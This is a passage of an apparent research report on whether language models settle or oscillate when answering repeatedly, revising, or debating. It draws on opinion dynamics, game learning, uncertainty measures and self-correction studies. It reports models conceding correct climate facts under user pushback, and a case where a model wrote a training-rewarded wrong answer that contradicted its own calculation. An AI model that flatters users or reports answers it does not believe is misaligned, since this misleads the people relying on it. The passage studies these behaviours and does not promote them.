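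*On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates the result that opinions in a bounded-confidence group always stop changing after finitely many rounds, at which point any two agents either agree or differ by more than the threshold. *A quadratic lower bound for the convergence rate* (2014) gives a worst case in which the number of rounds needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of agents.

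Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a different explanation for lasting division, in which agents never fully let go of their initial opinions. An agent with susceptibility λ updates by

xᵢ(t+1) = λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λ) xᵢ(0)

The two agents from the earlier example, who start at 1 and 0 and pay attention only to each other, swap opinions forever when λ = 1. When λ = 0.8, a fifth of the weight stays on each agent's initial opinion, and they settle at 0.56 and 0.44. A log of their answers would show them changing sides every round until the tenth, when both return to their original answers and stay there. An observer would therefore report an oscillation if the debate stopped after eight rounds, but a stable disagreement if it ran for fifteen.

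Two agents that never change their opinions can also hold a third in the middle. In another example from the tutorial, the third agent gives equal weight to itself and the other two, and it ends halfway between them wherever it started. If a model ended at 0.5 for this reason, its apparent doubt would come from its position between the other two. The equations do not distinguish an agent that holds firm because it has read the plumber's report from one that holds firm because its prompt forbids it to concede.

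### How language models respond to a peer

An average always lies within the range of the opinions it combines, but a language model's revised opinion sometimes does not. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the update rule directly in eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In each of 73,080 exchanges, a model started with a given probability for a claim, read a peer's probability, and gave a revised one. Dhayalkar calculated each probability from the model's probabilities for the digits of its answer, which avoids sampling noise.

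Dhayalkar measured influence as the share of the gap between the model's opinion and its peer's that the model closed. The share is 1 if the model adopted the peer's opinion and 0 if it ignored it. If a model at 0.6 reads a peer's opinion of 0.4 and moves to 0.7, the share is −0.5, because the model moved away by half the gap. No averaging rule can produce a negative share, including bounded confidence, which only changes which opinions enter the average. Dhayalkar found negative shares, moves outside the range between the two opinions, and shares that depended on the wording of the peer's message.

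The exchanges also shifted the average opinion, whereas in the martingale model the expected average stays constant. A steady shift of 0.02 a round would move a group from 0.3 to certainty in 35 rounds, and a group starting at 0.1 would need only ten more. Dhayalkar put the measured rules into simulations of 10,000 agents. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in outcomes, and for four of the eight models the population became confident of false claims. Because the models were small and the large populations were simulated, the result shows what a small bias can do when it accumulates, but not how often this happens among current systems.

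Averaging describes some language models well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of DeepSeek V3 agents discussing a neutral topic followed the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen averaging models almost perfectly, while groups of Mistral Large agents fitted them worst. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds bias terms to the equations to capture pulls unrelated to the agents' initial opinions. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), only some model families reach opinions outside the range of the initial ones. An operator therefore cannot assume that a protocol that settles with one language model will settle with another.

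### Learning in games

Agents with different aims can fail to settle even if they know everything. The usual candidate for a resting point is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may involve choosing at random.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that sensible learning may never reach equilibrium. In a version of his game, a chaser and a runner each choose 1, 2 or 3. The chaser scores by matching the runner's number, and the runner scores by choosing the number after the chaser's, with 1 following 3. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose each number a third of the time.

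Suppose each player instead chooses the best reply to the other's record of past moves. If both have been playing 1, the runner moves to 2. Once 2 dominates the runner's record, the chaser follows, and the runner moves on to 3. Play cycles through six combinations of moves forever. Each change has to outweigh a longer record than the last, so the stretches of constant play keep growing, and in the long run each is about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Because of these growing stretches, a log of the game would look more settled the longer it ran, even though the cycle never stops.

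Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that learning rules other than Shapley's can also fail to settle. They called a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, which the player often cannot know. No smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

Randomness and memory help a process settle. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell considered games with a pure equilibrium, one in which no player chooses at random. An uncoupled rule that uses only the last round cannot guarantee reaching such an equilibrium, but a random one that uses the last two rounds can. Failure may also be rare in practice. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many players, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

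A process that is guaranteed to converge can still be too slow to be useful. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with two actions per player, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs to get even close to an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

A more recent theorem drops the restriction to uncoupled rules. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presents games in which no dynamics of any kind converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that this result depends on a game with special numerical coincidences and a demanding definition of convergence. Without those conditions, convergent rules do exist, and the simplest is to head straight for an equilibrium. But computing even one step of that rule is as hard as finding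 the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always converges must have steps that are hard to compute, unless finding equilibria is itself easy.

These theorems show that agents adapting to each other do not always settle, though they don't imply that a particular pair of AI agents will cycle. Two pricing agents could keep changing their prices in response to each other forever, even with perfect information about the market, so collecting more evidence would not stop them.

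Shared aims make settling easier. If all agents have the same payoff and change one at a time, only when the change improves that payoff, it rises with every change, so they cannot return to an earlier state. They can still cycle if they change at the same time, as two people do when they keep stepping the same way in a corridor. When models working on a common task go in circles, it is worth checking whether they are changing at the same time before concluding that the question is hard.

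### Measured loops

Several researchers have run language models in loops and looked for fixed points and cycles in the text. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran deepseek-r1:8b in two loops of 50 steps, both starting from a sentence about the power of music to connect people. In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the wording slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning. In the other, Tacheny prompted it to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea. Tacheny used an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared sentences on a similarity scale adjusted to match human judgments.

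| | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | levels off near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable clusters found | 1 to 5, depending on how tight a cluster must be | none |

Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether the loop contracts or explores without end. The same model behaved very differently under the two prompts, but the evidence is only one run of each, from a single starting sentence.

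The negation loop also has structure that the clustering method could not detect. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered sentence describes reality as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed or ordered. The wording and exact topic keep changing, but the meaning repeats in a cycle of two, which is unsurprising because negating a claim twice tends to restore it. The method missed this cycle because it looked for stretches in which each sentence resembled the one before.

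In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found two-round cycles in repeated paraphrasing. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds and measured how many edits separated the versions. Each version resembled the one two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. In an example from GPT-4o-mini, a sentence about the filibuster alternated between "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection".

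Llama3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means that every version exactly matches the one two rounds earlier. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so this score alone does not establish a cycle. The evidence for alternation is that consecutive versions remained less similar than versions two rounds apart.

The cycles persisted through random changes of prompt, switches between four models, and higher sampling temperatures, until the output became nonsense. When Wang and colleagues extended the loop's memory by showing the model the previous version as well as the current one, and required the new version to differ from both, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three.

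The two paraphrase results are compatible because alternating between "safeguard" and "protection" registers as a change when measured by edits, but as almost no change when measured by meaning.

### Random variation and real movement

Two runs of the same loop can end in different places by chance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how often this happens before testing whether inserted text could redirect a loop. For each starting text, Kaplanski ran the loop twice without inserted text and once with text inserted partway through, then clustered the endings by meaning. Most runs used gpt-4o-mini, and the main tests lasted 30 steps.

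In the main set-up, the model kept adding to a text. The inserted text came from a late stage of another run, so it looked as though it belonged. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and 40 tokens are about 30 words.

| | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Two undisturbed runs end in different clusters | about 35% |
| Disturbed run ends in a different cluster, 40 tokens inserted | about 50% |
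| Disturbed run ends in a different cluster, highest level reached | about 67% |

Pairs of undisturbed runs differ 35% of the time, so the largest effect of the inserted text is about 32 percentage points, not the two thirds that the last figure alone might suggest. The 35% baseline depends on the clustering, since finer clusters would make more of these pairs count as different.

Fewer runs moved to a new cluster and stayed there. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 16% of runs jumped to a new cluster when the text was inserted and were in that same cluster at the end. This held for every length of inserted text up to 400 tokens. A looser count included runs that jumped and ended anywhere outside their original cluster, and it reached 36% at 400 tokens. When the loop kept its full history, the looser count passed 50% at about 400 tokens and levelled off at 75 to 80%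 by 1,500 tokens. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how much history the loop kept.

The update rule has an even clearer effect in a loop that keeps only the latest output. If the inserted text replaces that output, it becomes the whole of the next state, and nearly every run ends somewhere else. When Kaplanski let the model read the inserted text but kept the model's own output as the next state, only 12 to 32% of runs switched.

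### Limits of the comparison

These loops are dynamical systems in the general sense that each state leads to the next, but the theorems about dynamical systems may not apply to them. Many require a smooth or contracting *F*, which nobody can verify for a prompt and a language model. The state is also a text, which researchers observe only through embeddings, clusters or edit counts.

The labels depend on those choices. Tacheny calls the paraphrase loop contracting and the negation loop exploratory. Kaplanski, using a different model and different measures, calls paraphrase oscillatory and a similar summarise-and-negate loop absorbing, meaning it collapses into a narrow range of outputs. Kaplanski therefore calls a loop "attractor-like" if it passes at least three of four practical tests.

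The runs are also short, so a loop that looks stable for 15, 30 or 50 steps may still leave its cluster later. More importantly for an insurer, paraphrase, negation and free continuation have no right answer. These experiments show that the prompt and the memory rule can create or remove settling, but estimating how often an unsettled answer is wrong requires questions with known answers, as in experiments on answer flipping under self-revision.

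### From a failure to settle to a conclusion about the question

In the averaging models, the first-round opinions and the update rule determine everything that happens afterwards. An oscillation or a split therefore cannot add any information about the claim to what those opinions already contained. Agents that always adopt each other's answers will oscillate whenever they start out disagreeing, so their oscillation shows only that they disagreed in the first round. Later rounds can add information only if the agents do more than combine opinions, as with the private critique in the urn model.

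An insurer can infer uncertainty from a failure to settle only if it keeps the models, prompts, speaking order, memory and number of rounds the same from claim to claim. It also needs a baseline and repeated runs, because some runs will fail by chance and one run of each claim could not show a reliable difference. Suppose a disputed claim fails to settle in 14 of 20 runs, while claims with clear evidence fail in 7 of 20 under the same protocol. The difference of 35 percentage points is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not just noise.

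Such a difference would show that something about the disputed claim makes this protocol less likely to settle. The cause might be missing evidence, or a long file that pushes the early messages out of the agents' memory. Running the protocol on a clear claim with an equally long file would help tell the two apart.

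## Experiments on one model answering and revising repeatedly

The simplest deliberation to test is one model answering the same question many times, because no answer can influence another. Researchers have run these tests mostly on questions with known answers, so they can measure how often the model is wrong when its answers disagree. Revision is harder to interpret because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next.

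### Agreement among independent samples

Suppose the insurer asks a model ten times what caused the water damage. Six answers blame a washing-machine hose, three blame a cracked pipe and one blames the roof. The wording differs each time, so a program first groups the answers by meaning. The self-consistency share is then 6/10, or 0.6. Semantic entropy uses the whole distribution over the groups:

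−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Entropy distinguishes a split between two answers from wider disagreement, even when the most common answer has the same share of 0.6. A 6–4 split has an entropy of 0.67, while six matching answers and four that all differ have an entropy of 1.23.

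Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, and Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Kuhn's team measured how well entropy predicted errors in a separate answer that the model generated without randomness. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also scores the answer in the leading group. Results can differ depending on which answer is scored, so an insurer should score the one it would act on.

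In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 on five sets of general, arithmetic and biomedical questions. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning did nearly as well on four sets, but scored 0.68 on the biomedical set, where semantic entropy scored 0.84.

Calibration is less dependable. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 8.8 percentage points for semantic entropy in one set of tests, but 0.74 and 22.2 points in another. Another uncertainty measure, semantic density, ranked answers slightly better in the first set, at 0.84, but its calibration error was 19.4 points. An insurer could use either measure to decide which claims to check first,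 but would need to test it on its own claims before treating the scores as probabilities.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of them, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. They compared the self-consistency share with the confidence that the model stated when asked, averaged over the samples that gave the leading answer. They also tried a plain average of the two signals. The figures are AUROCs:

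| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Because two samples can only agree or disagree, the first row shows how much more often they disagreed when the chosen answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was about 41 percentage points in mathematics and about 27 in the humanities.

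Two samples with both signals did better than eight with either signal alone. The combined signals did worst on law questions, where the AUROC was 0.681 even with eight samples. Of the 17 tasks, law questions are probably the closest to the insurer's work.

Self-consistency may help reasoning models less because each sample has already tried and discarded several solutions before answering. In a comparison using equal numbers of tokens, agreement among gpt-oss-20b's samples was a weaker signal when the model reasoned at length than when it answered briefly. Del and colleagues give no calibration figures, because the share of samples that agree can take only a few values when there are few samples, and stated confidence is often on the wrong scale.

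For clinical questions, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that semantic entropy was the best signal overall and worked about as well in small models as in large ones. Reasoning models did not consistently give better uncertainty estimates than general-purpose models.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement among a model's repeated answers cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. All ten were right on 48.2% of the questions, all ten were wrong on 36.5%, and the other 15.4% had a mixture. At least 72% of the wrong answers therefore came from questions the model got wrong all ten times.

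The 36.5% is an upper limit on how often the model repeated one error ten times, because the ten wrong answers to a question may have differed from each other, in which case their entropy would have been high. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency, but appears to count correct samples instead of matching ones, which requires the answer key. This model's stated confidence was at its maximum 97.7% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance.

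Drawing more samples does not improve a vote when the samples are usually wrong. A different model might catch the error if it does not make the same one.

### Stopping early

Drawing the same number of samples for every question wastes computing power, because most questions produce little disagreement. Adaptive-Consistency, a method that Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, checks after each sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. In its simplest form, it compares the top two answers and stops sampling when the probability that the model gives the leading answer more often than the runner-up reaches 95%.

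If neither of the two answers is favored at the start, three matching samples give a probability of 94% and four give 97%, so sampling stops after four if they all agree. The 6–3–1 split gives only 83%, so sampling continues.

The rule saves effort by stopping early on questions that the model answers consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. But a model evenly divided between two answers has a one-in-eight chance of giving the same answer four times in a row, in which case the rule would record a disputed question as unanimous. The insurer should record the number of samples alongside the share, because four matching answers are weaker evidence of agreement than forty, and a question that used up the whole budget was probably contested.

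### Revision as a two-state process

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divided self-correction into two abilities, keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. In terms of the earlier formula, let *a* = 1 − *c* be the probability that a revision turns a right answer wrong, and *b* = *r* the probability that it turns a wrong answer right. If the accuracy now is *p*, after one revision it will be

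*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Over many rounds this approaches the earlier limit, now written *b*/(*a* + *b*), whatever the starting accuracy. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 the limit is 66.7%, and the distance from it shrinks by 30% each round:

| Revisions | Starting at 90% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 65.9% |

As in the earlier example, answers keep flipping at the limit, with 13.3% of them changing every round. A right answer lasts ten rounds on average and a wrong one five. Over thirty rounds, the answer to a single question would flip about four times, and the final answer would depend on when the process stopped.

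Two different patterns could also produce the same average. The answer to every question might flip in about two rounds out of fifteen, or the answers to 13.3% of questions might flip every round while the rest never change. Flipping would identify troublesome questions only in the second case, and telling the two cases apart requires data on each question.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* compared predicted and measured accuracy over five rounds of revision in eight models, and the curves matched closely. In those tests, the model saw its latest answer but no earlier ones when it revised, so a chat that keeps its whole history might behave differently.

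In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) tested whether rates measured for separate steps can be combined to predict final accuracy. The first of three models answered a problem, then answered again after reading the second model's solution, and the third model checked the result. When Reitich applied a single set of rates to new problems, the prediction for simultaneous equations was off by 12 percentage points. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced the error to under 2 points. An insurer should therefore measure *a* and *b* separately for water damage and theft.

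### What revision does to accuracy

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no earlier work showing that models can generally correct themselves using feedback they generate when prompted. They did succeed when they received reliable external feedback. More recent results vary widely by model and task.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers once without new evidence. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal inference). Zhang's counts for individual models give the values of *a* and *b* below, and the last column shows where accuracy would end up if those rates stayed constant.

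| Model and test | First answer right | After revision | *a* | *b* | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 87.6% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92.0% |

Revision improves accuracy only while accuracy is below the limit. Llama-3.1-70B started above it, so its accuracy fell even though it corrected more than a third of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, though it also changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones.

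The more accurate a model already is, the harder it is for revision to help. Reitich points out that at 75% accuracy, the chance of correcting a wrong answer (*b*) must be more than three times the chance of spoiling a right one (*a*), and at 95%, more than nineteen times. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that one round of self-correction lowered GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic problems from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so Reitich deduces that the revision spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers.

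These rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same first answers on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. More forceful instructions to switch increased harmful flips more than helpful flips. Extra material can also make revision more harmful. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, the model broke 28. When Reitich also supplied a second model's working material, Llama 3.2 broke 100.

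A model can show no flips because of the program that runs the revision. OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers before and after revision, with no flips. But in 432 cases the model had not explicitly chosen to keep its old answer, and Zhang's program kept it by default. The stable result therefore does not show that the model was confident.

Later revisions usually add little. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), the first correction round brought most of the improvement. Qwen3-4B kept improving over three rounds under the simplest rule, while Qwen3-8B peaked at the second. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that repeated self-revision stopped adding information about the right answer after the first pass. It recommends using further computing power for independent samples or outside checks.

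*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests one reason for the differences between models. DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors and gained almost nothing after the first round, while the older and weaker GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% by the third. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often find such a slip by rechecking its arithmetic, but that doesn't help if it set up the problem wrongly.

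### When the target is not in doubt

Revision can also fail when there is nothing to be uncertain about. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, for example that the text was seven words too long. The models could revise up to eight times.

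Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so the best models had almost no trouble with these tasks. Among the runs that failed, most repeated an earlier draft exactly:

| Failed runs | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated an earlier draft at some point | 84.8% | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| Ended with the same draft three times | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
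| Ended in a cycle of two to four drafts | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

Uncertainty about the goal cannot explain the failures, because the program's feedback included the exact error each time. Some models didn't make the requested edit. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, typically left the word count unchanged when the requested change was anywhere from cutting ten words to adding twenty.

Repetition was still a useful warning. On the exact-length task, Jiang and colleagues looked at runs that had not succeeded after four revisions. After adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other differences, they estimated that the odds of later success were about 5% as high for runs consisting entirely of repeats as for runs without repeats. If a run without repeats had a 50% chance of succeeding, a fully repetitive one would have about a 4.5% chance.

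Deleting the earlier conversation helped models escape repetition but seldom helped them finish. For Llama 3.1 8B, it made the next draft 42 percentage points more likely to be new, but raised the final success rate by only 11 points. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 and 5 points. In some other combinations of model and task, deleting the history made escape less likely. Restarting a stuck process may therefore be worth trying, but the new answer won't necessarily be better.

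### Pushback

In the experiments on revision without new evidence, the prompt asked the model to reconsider. A user who disagrees adds social pressure. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, which includes a test of how 15 models respond to this pressure. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged the models' correct answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence.

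Every model gave way on some answers, and some models endorsed false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that about 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If the changed answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, about 25 to 28 points of it came before the user had given any reason.

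Each later stage began with only the answers that had survived the earlier ones, so the early concessions do not prove that reasons add little. A fairer comparison would try each kind of challenge on a fresh set of answers.

Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report also gives no separate results for each model in this test. Illingworth tried three false claims and the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 27 conversations. None of the three gave way at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them when Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is small, but it suggests that some products concede considerably more readily than others.

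### Does a flip show doubt or compliance?

A flip is a reason to doubt the first answer if models abandon wrong answers more often than right ones. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so the likelihood ratio of a flip is *b*/*a*, the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers divided by the rate at which it abandons right ones. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the ratio was 6.4. The model's first answer was wrong on 10.7% of all questions, but on 43% of the questions where it flipped.

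Flips were therefore a good warning that the first answer might be wrong, but 57% of them replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so an insurer that accepted every revision from this model would lose accuracy. An insurer that instead sent the flipped cases, which had four times the usual error rate, to an adjuster would still miss 65% of the errors, because the model left those answers unchanged.

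The UNESCO test cannot provide such a ratio, because its researchers challenged only right answers. Suppose a model gives up 35% of its right answers under pressure. If it also gives up 90% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 2.6 and a concession is some evidence that the original answer was wrong. If it gives up 35% of its wrong ones too, the ratio is 1 and a concession shows only that the model tends to comply. Researchers would have to challenge wrong answers in the same way to tell these cases apart.

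A model is sometimes right to give way to a user. A customer who objects that the leak began on Tuesday may know something the model does not, and the model should then become less certain. But a user is unlikely to have information that changes established climate science, and saying "I disagree" provides almost no evidence about carbon dioxide. Many of the concessions in the UNESCO test were therefore probably compliance. Zhang's results also suggest compliance under forceful prompts, which added more harmful flips than helpful ones.

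The insurer could test its own model by asking each question several times in separate conversations, then following up with a neutral request to check the answer and with an objection that gives no reason. If the model changes its answer only after the objection, and its answers across the separate conversations agreed, compliance is a more likely explanation than doubt. Disagreement among those answers would make doubt more plausible, though a model can be both doubtful and compliant.

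### Circling within one answer

A reasoning model can also fail to settle before it gives its first answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) appeared at least 20 times. The test questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and each model could write about 30,000 tokens.

Every reasoning model looped on some problems when randomness was switched off, and within each family the larger models looped less. Some reasoning models looped heavily, while related models without reasoning training barely looped. Since both kinds of model faced the same problems, this difference suggests a fault in the process. Difficulty may still contribute, because the smaller models, which looped more, also find competition mathematics harder. When a looping response reaches the token limit,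 the operator may see only a missing answer.

Models can also switch between approaches without repeating themselves. In "Thoughts Are All Over the Place" (2025), Yue Wang and colleagues studied this in early reasoning models. Responses with wrong answers were longer and switched approach more often than those with correct answers. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that the researchers judged correct. In those cases, the model abandoned a promising approach too soon, so the switching was partly a failure of the process.

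Switching can be useful, because a model that notices a mistake has to switch to correct it. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures instability from changes in the model's word-by-word probabilities as it reasons. The paper distinguishes corrective instability, which accompanies a useful revision, from destructive instability, which accompanies failure, a distinction that can't be made by counting changes alone.

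The length of the reasoning is easier to measure, but it may reflect only the difficulty of the question, since hard questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Michael Hassid and colleagues controlled for difficulty in "Don't Overthink It" (2025) by comparing several samples for the same question. The shortest chains of reasoning were up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. An insurer would therefore learn more by comparing a long chain with others for the same claim than with the average over all claims.

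### Case reports from released models

A single episode cannot show how often something happens, but it can sometimes reveal the cause in more detail than a benchmark can. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February 2026, describes what the company calls "answer thrashing". *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, by Papirus, summarises this as the model working out one answer but outputting another. In a published example from training, the model repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, which training had rewarded because the problem was labelled with the wrong answer.

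The model's reasoning sounded confused, and Papirus reports that internal features associated with panic, frustration and anxiety were active during such episodes. The cause was a conflict between the answer the model had computed and the one training had reinforced. The model did not doubt the mathematics, since its calculation kept giving the same result.

Self-consistency could miss this fault, since ten samples might all end in 48. An adjuster who saw only those final answers would have no reason to suspect a problem, but comparing each answer with the reasoning before it would reveal the mismatch.

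The seahorse emoji loops of 2025 had a different cause. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse, but when users asked for one, many models said it existed. They then printed a fish or a horse, acknowledged the mistake and tried again, sometimes for many lines.

Theia Vogel examined this in "Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?" (2025), using a technique that shows which words are most likely at a model's intermediate layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, Vogel found what looked like a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". The model's fixed vocabulary has no seahorse emoji, so the final step produced the nearest one available. The model could react to the wrong emoji only after it appeared in the text, and the next attempt failed for the same reason.

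The loop began with a confident false belief and continued because of a fault in generating the output. Asking the model to think again could restart the loop, and a second model might share the false belief, but searching the official emoji list would settle the question.

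## Experiments on debate between cooperating models

When several models debate an insurance claim, the insurer can check whether their votes differ before or after the debate. Experiments suggest that disagreement before the debate is the better warning.

### What the first vote predicts

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 computer programs were correct, without seeing one another's verdicts. Each program's full set of tests determined who was right. The majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs that split the judges 4–3, and on 85.5% of the rest.

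The majority was wrong in 34.7% of 4–3 votes, compared with 17.8% of all votes, so a 4–3 split had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for a majority error. But 4–3 votes accounted for only 34 of the majority's 107 errors. An insurer that sent only claims with 4–3 votes to an adjuster would miss about two thirds of the errors.

### What happens when the judges confer

After the first vote, each judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and judged the program again. The judges did this three times. On the 291 programs for which every verdict was readable throughout, disagreement almost vanished after one exchange:

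| | First vote | After one exchange | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Programs split 4–3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdicts changed since the previous vote | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. At the first vote, at least one judge dissented on 16 of the majority's 24 errors. After three exchanges, 22 errors remained, and the judges were unanimous on all of them.

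The exchange removed disagreement that could have warned of an error, but on these programs disagreement was a weak warning. At the first vote, the judges had also disagreed on 60% of the programs that the majority got right, so the likelihood ratio for any dissent was only 1.1. Divided votes were wrong 9.1% of the time and unanimous ones 7.0%. Close votes are more informative, but this group started with only ten of them.

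Seven matching verdicts were weaker evidence than seven independent ones would have been, even before the judges conferred. If the judges had been independent and equally accurate, and a 4–3 majority was right 65.3% of the time, a 7–0 vote would have been wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

The experiment also tested an outside check by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. This corrected the majority's verdict on two programs at the first vote but changed nothing after any of the exchanges, because a single vote can only reverse a 4–3 result. If the insurer wants a plumber's report to count as one vote among seven, it should add the report before the models confer.

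A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems had a similar result. One exchange raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong answers rose from one to seven.

### What the agreement came from

Persuasion is the obvious explanation, so the experiment repeated the first exchange with parts of it missing. In one control, each judge simply took a second careful look, with no information about the others. In another, it saw the others' real verdicts without their reasoning. In a third, it saw random verdicts with stock justifications. The random verdicts said "correct" 82% of the time, which matched how often the judges really said it. For the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition, the results were:

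| | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| First vote | 43.2% |
| Second look, no peers | 83.6% |
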